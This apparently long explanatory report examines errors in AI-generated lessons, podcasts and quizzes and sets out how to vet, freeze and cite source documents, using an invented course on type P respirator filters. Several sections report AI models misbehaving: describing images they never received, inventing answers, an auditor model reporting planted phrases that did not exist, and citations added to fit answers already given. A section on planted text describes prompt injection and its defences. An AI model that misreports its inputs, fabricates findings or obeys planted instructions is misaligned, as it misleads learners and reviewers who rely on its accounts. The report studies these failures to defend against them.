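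Good test results don't rule out errors in a lesson. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, learned about as much from an hour of AI tutoring as from an hour with a human tutor. In the classroom trial of AI-OER Studio, 39 pupils with AI-written chapters averaged 78% on the final test, compared with 68% for 39 pupils with a fixed textbook. A test can expose an error in the lesson only if a question covers that point and the answer key doesn't repeat the error.

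Using a model to rate many lessons is cheaper than using teachers, but its ratings may not match theirs. Oak National Academy's *AI in education* describes efforts to improve an automatic rater for lessons from its AI planning tool. The rater's agreement with expert teachers rose from 0.17 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Study guides and podcasts

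Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into study guides, quizzes and podcasts with two AI hosts. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) notes that most research articles about these podcasts in teaching and patient education recommend them enthusiastically, though some warn of errors. Experts and trained students have done only a few checks, all of them small.

Ian Flynn, a geologist at the University of Pittsburgh, and a co-author used NotebookLM to make podcasts from three papers on Martian volcanoes. According to Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher* (2026), they found errors in all three podcasts, always at the end. One podcast went from the discovery of a volcanic feature to liquid water and possible life on Mars, neither of which was in the paper. Three podcasts are too few to establish a pattern, but a reviewer who listened only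 to the first few minutes of these would have missed the errors.

In *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked 230 pharmacy students to assess NotebookLM podcasts about three clinical trials. Each student heard the podcast on a trial they had already studied and presented. Of those who answered each question, 73% called the podcast accurate and 4% called it inaccurate. But 32% found it misleading and 77% said it left out important information.

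At least nine students must have thought their podcast was both accurate and misleading, because 70 called it misleading and only 61 did not call it accurate. A lesson that quotes manual A correctly but omits report B would likewise be accurate but misleading. However, the students were novices, nobody checked whether their judgments were right, and the podcasts date from August 2024.

There is even less evidence on medical training. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues (2026) had six physicians rate two podcasts that teach doctors how to teach. All six found the podcasts useful, but the specialists in medical education among them warned that the material might be oversimplified. None of the seven items on the rating form covered the accuracy of the content.

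*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) counted errors in answers to questions about documents, not in lessons. It found hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. Because the sample was so small, NotebookLM's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 38%. Its two bad answers contained three errors each on average, so finding no errors in a few answers is not very reassuring. People who have used NotebookLM for real courses do not seem to trust its first drafts. In a university course described in *Verified, not generated* (2026), a teaching assistant checked every study guide, podcast and quiz, and the first drafts were "usable but not releasable".

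### Simplification that removes conditions

VitalSource, an e-textbook company, lets students highlight a difficult passage and ask GPT-4o for a simpler version. In *Improving Textbook Accessibility through AI Simplification*, its researchers Johnson, Jerome and colleagues compared the two versions for 54,371 requests. The average reading level fell from above grade 16 (university level) to about grade 9. The simplified passages were on average 80% as long as the originals.

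To test whether the meaning had survived, the researchers used software to score how similar the two versions were. It compared lists of numbers representing each text, as a document search does. The similarity reached their threshold of 0.7 in 94.5% of cases. They had chosen this threshold by having another OpenAI model rate samples of 40 pairs, and they reviewed some of its ratings themselves.

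Passages counted in the 94.5% may still have lost conditions. "Type P filters last 8 hours" would probably pass because it is very similar to "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust". One of the paper's own examples also lost a qualification. In the original passage, an animal that begins a fixed-action pattern, a kind of instinctive routine, "usually" continues even if the trigger disappears. The simplified version omits "usually". This passage did fall below the threshold, probably because the model had cut almost two-thirds of the text. Johnson and colleagues present it as an example of heavy condensing that preserved the central contrast and don't mention the omission, though they acknowledge that heavy condensing sometimes removed important qualifications.

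The prompt included instructions to use simpler sentences and more general vocabulary, but none to keep conditions and limits. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the key question is whether a reader can recover the context that a summary removes. A learner could recover "in dry dust" from a link to the right page of manual A, but a podcast listener would probably not know that anything was missing.

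### Conclusions broader than the evidence

In the largest test of how models broaden scientific findings, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts (200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles). For the newer models, they used 100 medical abstracts and counted the summaries that introduced a broader kind of conclusion than the abstract contained. Depending on the prompt, this happened in 8 to 26% of summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 to 61% by ChatGPT-4o and 57 to 73% by Llama 3.3.

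In one case, a trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Human experts' summaries of the same 100 medical articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. However, the experts were writing for other experts and might simplify more for beginners.

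Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies often made them overgeneralize more. With that instruction, the share of DeepSeek's summaries with a new broad conclusion rose from 29% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14% to 8%. Current models may respond differently, since the newest ones in this study date from early 2025. A course producer should test such an instruction before relying on it.

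In the invented course, a lesson might turn report B's "failed after 5 hours" into "Type P filters fail after 5 hours in humid air", which makes a rule out of one test. It might also add the advice "Change type P filters every 5 hours." This advice appears in neither document, and it is less cautious than it sounds because the filters in the test had already failed by 5 hours.

Peters and Chin-Yee's method would catch both changes but miss the removal of "in dry dust" from manual A's sentence, "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust." That sentence is already a present-tense statement about a whole category, so dropping the phrase would not move it into a broader class.

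A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how people and models interpret such statements. In it, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees rated 18 research findings, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek provided 100 sets of ratings. Some findings were unqualified, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or hedged. Laypeople rated the unqualified findings as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

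An expert reviewer may read "Type P filters last 8 hours" as a rule of thumb with the usual exceptions and let it pass, while a learner takes it to apply without exception. The study's findings came from psychology and medicine, so applying them to safety equipment is a guess, but a reasonable one.

### Analogies and quiz answers

An apt analogy can still lead a learner to a false conclusion. "A filter is like a sponge that slowly fills with dust" explains why filters stop working, but people rinse sponges, so a learner might wash a filter even if manual A forbids it. An automatic checker might not reject the sentence, because it doesn't mention washing. How often analogies mislead learners this way is unknown. Flynn and his co-author called the analogies in their three podcasts fairly accurate, and none of the studies above counted misleading ones.

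Yasuhara and colleagues had Gemini write a fable and a fictional listener's letter to make the research papers more engaging, then uploaded these to NotebookLM with the papers. A detail from the fable could then appear in the resulting podcast as if it came from one of the papers. They say educators must check these texts against the papers first. In the invented course, such texts should stay out of the source set.

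Quizzes raise a different problem, because an answer key needs one correct answer even when the source documents don't provide one. For example, a quiz might ask "How long does a type P filter last?", offer 5, 8 and 12 hours as options, and mark 8 as correct. The answer depends on whether the air is dry or humid, which the question doesn't mention. A learner who pictures a damp tunnel and chooses 5 loses a mark for the safer answer. The question "What is the longest that a type P filter lasts in dry dust, according to manual A?" has a clear answer.

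There is little evidence on how often answer keys are wrong. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, students could click a button to disagree with the answer to an AI-written practice problem. They disputed about 11% of the maths answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model. This doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because some of these students were surely mistaken and others must have accepted wrong answers. Still, models whose practice problems the expert tutors preferred tended to get fewer disputes. Students could also work out the answers to these exam problems, whereas a learner who has never seen manual A has no way to dispute a claim about filters.

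### The count that is missing

The studies of teaching material differ greatly in what the model had to work from:

| Study | Documents behind each item | Items judged | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | None | 15 lesson plans | Software |
| Lin and colleagues | Selected research articles | 15 lessons | 2 tutors, plus a third for disagreements |
| *Rethinking the Textbook* | None | 2 chapters | 12 education experts |
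| OpenStax | One textbook section | Not stated | Teachers |
| Flynn and co-author, in Pittwire | One paper | 3 podcasts | The 2 researchers |
| Shoulders and colleagues | One clinical trial | 3 podcasts | 230 students |
| Yasuhara and colleagues | One paper and an invented text | 2 podcasts | 6 physicians |
| Johnson and colleagues | One passage and its surroundings | 54,371 simplified passages | Software, with a model rating samples |

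None of these studies reports how many claims per lesson lack support, and only Lin and colleagues had a model combine several documents into one lesson. The test by Al Kalbani and colleagues is closer in scale to the invented course, since each tool merged 102 articles, but the tools produced research syntheses, without the simplification, analogies and quizzes that a lesson adds. One of the test's two reviewers was the lead author of the published review.

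A direct study would divide finished lessons into claims, check each claim against all the sources, and record how serious each error is. It would do this before and after simplification to measure how many errors the teaching style adds. For the invented course, each version would require 1,200 judgments. At five minutes each, that is 100 hours of expert time, which may explain why researchers ask for ratings instead.

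## Choosing, checking and freezing the sources

A lesson can be perfectly faithful to a bad source, so a person has to judge the sources, preferably before 1,200 claims depend on them.

### Which documents to admit

The *subject reviewer*, who has expertise in the topic and also checks the lesson before release, is the best person to choose the sources. For each candidate document, the reviewer asks whether its publisher has authority on the points the lesson will take from it. Manual A comes from the manufacturer, so it is a good source on fitting and storing type P filters. It is a weak source on rival products, and the manufacturer is an interested party on whether type P filters are the best choice. In Seo and colleagues' study, 27.1% of citations were unsuitable, which suggests that models left to choose web sources often choose badly.

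The reviewer also needs to know which edition is current. A model that receives both the third and fourth editions of manual A may take a number from one and a warning from the other. The sources should include the older edition only if learners still use the older filters, and the lesson then has to name the edition it follows.

Several documents may repeat one original source. Suppose six of the 30 documents give 8 hours for type P filters, but five of them copied the figure from the sixth, manual A. The six documents then represent only one measurement, but a model that merges the sources may treat 8 hours as the consensus and report B as an outlier. Identical phrasing and shared misprints are good signs of copying. Where the wording differs, someone has to trace the references back to where the figure first appeared. The reviewer can then drop the copies or mark them as derived from A.

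### Retracted papers and AI-written pages

If the source set includes research papers, the reviewer has to check whether a journal has retracted any of them, and asking a model is a bad way to do it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly denied the retraction in 82 to 88% of cases, and when they did recognize one, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They made only 55 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound articles. A warning from a model is worth following up, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that an article hasn't been retracted. Models are probably even worse at recognizing obscure retractions.

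Looking up each paper on the journal's website and in a retraction database takes a few minutes. A retracted result can also get into a lesson through a review article that cites it, so for passages about safety the reviewer should look up the studies behind the review too.

Web pages raise a different problem, because a model may have written them. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The detector can be wrong, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But such a page may well be a summary of another document, with the conditions already missing, and a lesson based on it would then be a summary of a summary. The reviewer should replace the page with the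 original if they can find it, and leave the page out if nobody can tell what it is based on.

### Planted text

Some people publish text to influence AI answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that promote AI-generated content to put themselves first in lists of the "best" products. A false statement planted this way looks like any other statement, so nothing obvious would lead a model to reject it.

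The main defense is to let the drafting software read only the 30 admitted documents, which stops a planted web page from entering halfway through. If an error in a claim could injure someone, the reviewer should also require a second source that did not get its information from the first.

Planted text can also contain instructions to the model, an attack called *prompt injection*. Developers have made progress against it, but the problem still exists. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These attackers wanted the model to steal data or make payments, so the figures are only weak evidence about lesson writing.

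The software should give the model documents as material to read, with a standing rule that nothing in them is a command. Models don't always follow such a rule, so the drafting model should also be unable to send messages, delete files or search the web. These measures don't protect against false claims planted in a document, such as "Type P filters last 12 hours", because such claims contain no instructions.

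When a model checks the 30 documents for planted text, smaller batches are safer than all 30 at once. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that was given large batches of documents and found only 4 of the 144 phrases that researchers had planted. The model also reported contaminants, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "flying pancake", that appeared in none of the documents. An ordinary text search would have exposed these inventions, because it shows whether a reported phrase is in the document.

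### Mistakes in good textbooks

Respected sources contain errors too. In 2026, Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues tested a system that reads a textbook and lists possible mistakes (*Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*). One model looks for technical errors, another checks factual claims, and a third discards findings it classifies as false alarms.

The system reported 56 technical errors in a 283-page Romanian school textbook on computing. An expert judged 35 of these reports correct, 13 debatable and 8 wrong. That is about one confirmed error for every eight pages, and the true number could be higher because nobody measured how many errors the system missed. Some of the confirmed errors would have mattered to a pupil. The book defined a perfect number incorrectly, with an example that worked only by coincidence, and a search program told the user that the value was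 present whether or not it was.

All 18 of the system's findings about invalid code were correct, but only 8 of its 18 findings about contradictions were. Contradictions are closer to what a course on filters would need it to find. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to whether a finding was correct, averaging 0.62 for correct findings and 0.43 for incorrect ones but with a lot of overlap. Another weakness is that the reviewer never sees what the third model discarded.

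The researchers also ran the system on a history textbook, where it reported 72 problems that no expert has validated. In one, the names of the Nobel laureates Banting and Macleod appeared as "Bauting" and "Meheod". This run used text that software had extracted from the file, so the misspellings may come from the extraction rather than the printed book.

When an audit finds a real error in an admitted document, it is better to record the error, block the passage from use and admit another document that has the point right than to quietly correct the stored copy. After a quiet correction, the lesson would disagree with its own source, and a later reviewer would not know why. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a similar checker for published AI research papers. The checker suggests a correction only where the change is clearly safe, such as fixing a mislabeled figure, and otherwise returns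 "No immediate fix".

### Tables, footnotes and scans

Suppose manual A also has a table that gives the life of a type P filter as "8 h*", with the footnote "*dry dust only". If the software that converts the manual to text drops the footnote, the condition is lost before any model starts writing. Later checks will all miss the error because they compare the lesson with the same damaged text.

Software still makes many mistakes of this kind, particularly with scans. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on 1,475 artificial pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a real-world version that researchers had photographed, photocopied or captured from a screen. The best average was 79.69 out of 100, and models lost an average of 11.61 points between the clean and real-world versions. TeleOCR, the best model on clean pages, fell from 87 to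 69, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth place to first. A producer with old photocopies should therefore test the software on those photocopies. Even on a clean page, one model left out a label and its 25% weight but kept the neighboring labels and all three scores, so a reader could easily match a score to the wrong label.

An overall score can hide a serious error, since one wrong digit hardly changes the average for a long page. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes at least ten points off an otherwise correct page for any error that could mislead a reader, such as a changed amount or a value under the wrong column heading. The best specialized software scored 90.1, and the best general model that read the page images directly scored 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells such software. They also tested for lost strikethrough. If someone has crossed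 out "8 hours" in a draft manual and written "6 hours" beside it, plain text may contain both.

Software that looks for garbled text will catch only some of this. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a language model for Tamil, describes an automatic score for damage in scanned books. When the researchers read ten scanned documents that had passed, three had lines from two columns mixed together. None of their rules could detect a misreading that produced another valid word. An English equivalent would be "type P filters are now washable" where the manual has "not washable".

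Comparing 30 whole documents with their extracted text would take too long for most producers. A reasonable compromise is to convert each document with two different programs, use software to list every number and negation that differs between the two versions, and check each difference against the original. Someone should also check every table, footnote and safety warning this way, since both programs can make the same mistake.

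### Files that never arrived

A model may also write about a document it never received, so a failed upload can go unnoticed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image over 60% of the time. With additional instructions of the kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so in 90 to 100% of cases.

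In its own tests, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and counted how often its models answered as if they could see them. It also gave the models questions that needed a web search while the browsing tool was broken. The first two rows come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a report on the model's safety tests), and the others from *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

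| Model | Failures with images removed | Failures with browsing broken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54% or 89% | 9% |

GPT-5's improvement followed training in which OpenAI removed important content from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. This may be why its 9% is so far below what Asadi and colleagues found. The improvement didn't last in GPT-5.2, which answered 54% of the time when the formatting instructions were lenient and 88.8% when they were strict, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over declining to answer. The strictness of the formatting instructions made almost no difference for GPT-5.1.

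It is unclear how the newest models would do on the removed-image test. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, do not include it. The GPT-6 Astra card, from September, reports a related test in which the search tool is unavailable. Astra failed to admit the problem a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to missing images.

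Strict formats are common in course production, where software may require the model to fill in a field such as "maximum hours of use". Every such form needs to allow the answers "document not received" and "not in the document". The second is needed even when all the files arrive. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, at the shortest length tested, 17 of 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of the questions that the supplied documents didn't answer.

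Researchers have tried to stop models from answering about missing images. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a separate program to check whether an image fits the question before releasing the answer. Fourteen models had answered without relevant images in 57.3 to 75.0% of cases, and the program cut this to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that eliminated answers about blank images but also led to some refusals when the image was fine. Most of the remaining failures involved a real image of the right kind, but not the one the question was about. The equivalent in a course is using the third edition of manual A instead of the fourth, which a model is also unlikely to detect.

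Ordinary software can do much of this checking without relying on the model's own account of what it received. It can count the pages and characters it sends and compare them with the stored files. A producer can also add a random code to the end of the text sent from each document and ask the model to repeat all 30 codes. A missing code reveals a missing or shortened file, although a correct one does not prove that the model received everything before it.

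### Freezing the set

Once the documents have passed these checks, the producer fixes the source set so that everyone works from the same text:

1. Save a copy of each original file where nobody can edit it. A link is not enough, because the page behind it can change.
2. Record the edition, the publication date, the date of download and the date of the last check for retractions or newer editions.
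3. Compute a *fingerprint* of each file. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and changing even a comma in the file gives a different string. Anyone can repeat the calculation later to confirm that the file is the same. The extracted text needs its own fingerprint, because a newer version of the conversion software may produce different text from the same file.
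4. Divide the extracted text into passages and give each a permanent number, such as A-0214.
5. Give the whole list a version number and allow the drafting software to read only what is on it.

The passages in step 4 should not overlap, because a sentence that falls in two passages would have two numbers. Search software often uses overlapping passages, as in the tutoring system described earlier, so the numbers should go on paragraphs and table rows, with a record of which ones each search passage covers. A numbered table row should include its column headings and footnotes, so that "8 h" never appears without "dry dust only". If someone later corrects a passage, the new text should get a new number, and the old number should not be reused because a draft may still cite it.

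A fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed, so a manual full of errors would still match. If the manufacturer publishes a fifth edition, the source set needs a new version, and someone has to decide what happens to lessons already in use.

All this goes into a *source register*, a table with an entry for each document. These are the entries for A and B, with invented details:

| | Document A | Document B |
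|---|---|---|
| Type and publisher | Manual, from the manufacturer | Test report, from an independent laboratory |
| Edition and date | Fourth edition, March 2024; replaces the third | First version, June 2025 |
| Last status check | November 2, 2026: no newer edition | November 2, 2026: no correction or withdrawal |
| Admitted for | Fitting, storing and replacing type P filters | The results of this test |
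| Not admitted for | Comparisons with other products | General limits on filter life |
| Copies in the set | F and K take their figures from A | None |
| File fingerprint (start) | 9c1e47ab | 52d08f3e |
| Check of extracted text | Tables compared by eye; one lost footnote restored | Two programs agreed on all numbers |
| Passage on filter life | A-0214: "Type P filters last up to 8 hours in dry dust." | B-0037: "In humid air, type P filters failed after 5 hours." |
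| Open conflicts | Conflict 1 | Conflict 1 |

### Leaving the conflict to a person

Both passages on filter life can be true, but they belong in the register as a conflict, because a model that merges them might keep only the 8 hours or average the two figures into one that neither document contains. A model can help find such pairs but should not settle them.

| Conflict 1 | |
|---|---|
| Passages | A-0214 and B-0037 |
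| Difference | 8 hours in dry dust; failure after 5 hours in humid air |
| Likely explanation | Different humidity; the reviewer should check whether the dust and the definition of failure also differed |
| Question | What should the lesson tell someone who works in humid air? |
| Rule until settled | No sentence may give a filter life without its conditions, and none may give a safe time for humid air |
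| Who decides | The subject reviewer |
| Decision, reason and date | Open |

A lesson that gives both results with their conditions would be faithful to the sources, but it wouldn't tell a learner in a damp tunnel when to change the filter. Neither document gives a safe time for humid air, so the reviewer may have to ask the manufacturer for one and add the written reply to the source set before anyone drafts the lesson.

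## Drafting so that every claim keeps its source

Every passage in a frozen source set has a permanent number, such as A-0214 for the manual's sentence on filter life. The next task is to write lessons that cite the right numbers for each claim. The model can cite passages as it writes, write first and find support afterwards, or select passages first and write only from those.

### Citing while writing

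Software searches the source set and gives the model the passages it finds, numbered, with an instruction to put a passage number after each claim. The model writes the text and citations together, so a draft can take a single request. Many current systems work this way because it is simple and cheap.

The model may leave claims uncited, attach the wrong number, or cite a whole document where one sentence would do. "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours [B]" is a typical failure. Report B exists and is about type P filters, so the form of the citation doesn't reveal the problem.

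### Finding support afterwards

The model first writes a draft without citations. Software then divides the draft into claims and searches the source set for passages relevant to each claim, and a model attaches those that seem to support it. More thorough versions verify each citation and search again if it fails. Unlike the other two methods, this one also works on existing lessons.

Its weakness is that the search looks for passages that resemble the claim, and 30 documents about breathing protection will contain one for almost any sentence about filters. For "Type P filters protect you for 8 hours", the search would probably find A-0214, and a model that checks loosely would attach it. The sentence would have a plausible citation but still lack its condition.

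In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare adding citations after writing with citing while writing. They recommend adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses. On ALCE, a set of open questions, their most elaborate method for adding citations afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for the most elaborate method for citing while writing.

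However, those two methods differ in more than timing. One searches repeatedly and verifies its citations, while the other has the model reason step by step. The plain retrieval results are a fairer comparison because both sides use the same kind of search. In this table, coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the text, and correctness combines a score for wrong citations with a score for missing ones.

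| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (single factual claims) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing afterwards had higher citation coverage on all four datasets but lower citation correctness on three. It was also slower on three, although the paper describes citing while writing as the slow option. That description fits only the step-by-step method, which took 17 seconds per question on ALCE, compared with 6 for its elaborate counterpart.

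On FEVER, every citation the step-by-step method gave was correct, but its coverage was only 27%. That might be a good trade for a safety course, because software can list every sentence without a citation, whereas someone has to read the source to find a wrong citation.

The absolute numbers matter less, because nearly all the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and some results are hard to explain. On ALCE, citing afterwards without search scored 88% for correctness, more than twice the score of any method that used search, yet Saxena and colleagues conclude that search is the main source of good citations. Two citation experts from a university library also checked samples by hand and found that every claim had proper support in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written along the way. But 37% and 41% of outputs, respectively, contained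 a citation that was invented or came from outside the dataset. A program that accepts only numbers from the source register would block most of those citations.

### Selecting passages first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the usual order. Their system works in three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages that it wants to use, word for word. Software looks for each one in the documents and discards any that it can't find.
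2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each future sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text flows.

Each sentence cites the passages in its group, so its citations are chosen before it is written. In a variant, the model plans and writes in the same step. Slobodkin and colleagues used an early Gemini model to compare both versions with a third method, in which the model adds citations as it writes. An automatic checker estimated the share of sentences whose citations supported them.

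| Method | Supported sentences in answers | Supported sentences in summaries | Cited text per sentence in answers | Cited text per sentence in summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | 50% | 89% | 2,153 tokens | 844 tokens |
| Selecting first, then planning, then writing | 79% | 80% | 65 tokens | 93 tokens |
| Selecting first, then planning and writing together | 89% | 73% | 48 tokens | 75 tokens |

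Selecting first did much better on answers to questions, perhaps partly because citing while writing left 27% of the sentences in answers without a citation and selecting first left none. But selecting first did worse on multi-document summaries, which are closer to lessons.

The comparison on summaries is a little unfair, because the citations made while writing pointed to whole documents, which are more likely to support a sentence than a 93-token passage is. Some sentences that failed may have been faithful to the document but not to the selected passage, though a reviewer would still have to read beyond the cited passage to find that out.

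The clearer benefit is faster checking. Slobodkin and colleagues report that short citations roughly halved the time people needed to verify a text. If that result carried over to lessons, it would save about 50 of the 100 hours needed to check 1,200 claims at five minutes each.

Selecting first costs more because each sentence needs a separate request, which adds up over 12 lessons. Selection also typically fails by leaving something out. If the model selects "Type P filters last up to 8 hours" without "in dry dust", the condition is lost before writing begins. If it overlooks report B, no later step will add it. A producer can reduce the first risk by making the model select whole numbered passages, and the second by having software add every passage that the source register lists as conflicting with a selected one.

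A model can write an unfaithful sentence even when it has the right passages. From A-0214 and B-0037, it could write, "Type P filters last 5 to 8 hours, depending on humidity." This wrongly suggests that 5 hours in humid air is safe, even though it sounds like a fair summary of both passages. The model in Slobodkin and colleagues' system was also given the selected passages inside their documents, so it could have added something from the surrounding text or from its own training.

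For a course with a fixed source set, selecting first still seems best, mainly because it leaves a record of what the model was supposed to use. The support scores come from an old model, though, and a producer should try one lesson with each method before committing to one for all 12.

### Why a correct citation may not show what the model used

A model may write a sentence from memory even when the sentence cites a manual that supports it. Citations that a system chooses after the sentence is written can't show where the sentence came from. Citations that the model writes as it drafts might show this, but there are reasons to doubt it.

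Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested this on Command-R+, which Cohere trained to cite documents, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of the paper with the Berlin example. They gave the model questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. In one answer, it named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to an unrelated article about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, included it among the passages and asked again. The model gave the same answer and also cited the Nixon article.

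They repeated this with three kinds of altered document and kept only the cases in which the cited words stayed the same:

| Document with the added words | Share that the model cited |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% (273 of 476) |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% (290 of 525) |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the worst condition. The share of ordinary citations that the model adds to fit an answer it already has is unknown. Citing an altered document can also be reasonable. An actor's name at the end of a passage about *Rocky* is a fair hint, and when the model received only the altered document, it produced the same words in 14 to 21% of cases. The 12% figure for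 random documents is lower but is more convincing evidence of unfaithful citation.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short questions, such as one about the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time. After each change they measured the model's preference between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one.

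Many components contributed to the decision to cite. Early ones detect that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appears in the document, and later ones combine this with other signals. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss applied a 20% boost to the components that favor citing, the model added over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. This suggests that the decision to cite is at least partly separate from producing the answer.

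The study's design may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching the name was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The study also covers only one small model. It did not trace how that model arrived at its answers, so it doesn't show that they came from memory. But if larger models cite in a similar way, the words "type P filters" in report B could have been enough to produce the "[B]" in the filter sentence.

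Wallat and colleagues propose that if the relevant fact in a cited document changes, the statement or the evidence for it should change too. A producer could turn this into a rough test by replacing 8 hours with 9 in a test copy of manual A, making the same change in documents F and K, which copy the figure, and generating the lesson again. If the draft still gives 8 hours and cites A, the citation does not show where the number came from. If the draft gives 9, the model did use the documents, at least in that run.

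They also suggest letting the model cite its own memory as a source. In a course, the prompt could tell the model to mark any sentence that the passages don't support as "no source", so that software can remove it or send it to the subject reviewer. If the model can only choose among passage numbers, it has to attach one to every sentence, including those that no passage supports.

### Leaving references and quotations to a program

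A model can cite a source by writing only a number, such as "A-0214". A program then looks the number up in the source register and prints the title, edition and page. The program rejects any number that is not in the register.

The research organization FirstPrinciples tried something similar in a system that writes physics reports. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe two versions. In the older one, a model wrote the reference list, and 12 of 725 references were flawed, two of them entirely invented. In the newer one, a program built the list from stored records, and 2 of 907 were flawed, neither invented. The developers made this comparison themselves, using a single run of each version.

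Sadeghi and Khajavi report that cited papers supported a larger share of claims in the newer version, but contradicted them about as often as before. An automatic checker found contradictions in 65 of 3,293 cases in the older version and 86 of 4,611 in the newer one, about 2% in each. A program can guarantee that "A-0214" leads to the right sentence in the right edition, but it can't guarantee that the model was right to cite A-0214 rather than B-0037.

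Software can check quotations in the same way. If the model has to supply a quote for each claim, the software can search for the quote in the stored text and reject it if it isn't there. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, but not in numbers or in words like "not". It should also report whatever it rejects. Slobodkin and colleagues' system dropped passages that the model had miscopied, so a copying error became an omission. For models they had specially trained, they used a stricter method that prevented miscopying by letting the model produce only sequences of words from the documents.

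A more direct solution is for the system to return the position of the supporting passage instead of retyping it. For example, it reports that the support is in manual A, from character 48,210 to character 48,256, and a program copies the text from there. The position is valid only for that exact version of the extracted text, which is one reason to store a fingerprint of that text. If the passages are numbered, the system can return the passage number instead, which is easier for people to read.

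None of these checks can show whether a passage supports the claim. In the guideline study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 copied nearly all its quotes exactly, but most of its claims were not fully supported by those quotes.

Programs can protect the content of a passage as well as its location. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, extract specifications from electronic component datasheets. They noticed that models sometimes alter information when they write it out again. In their system, a model extracts each specification once, with its value, unit, conditions and source passage. After that, the model only issues instructions, such as merging two records or moving one, and a program carries them out on the stored originals.

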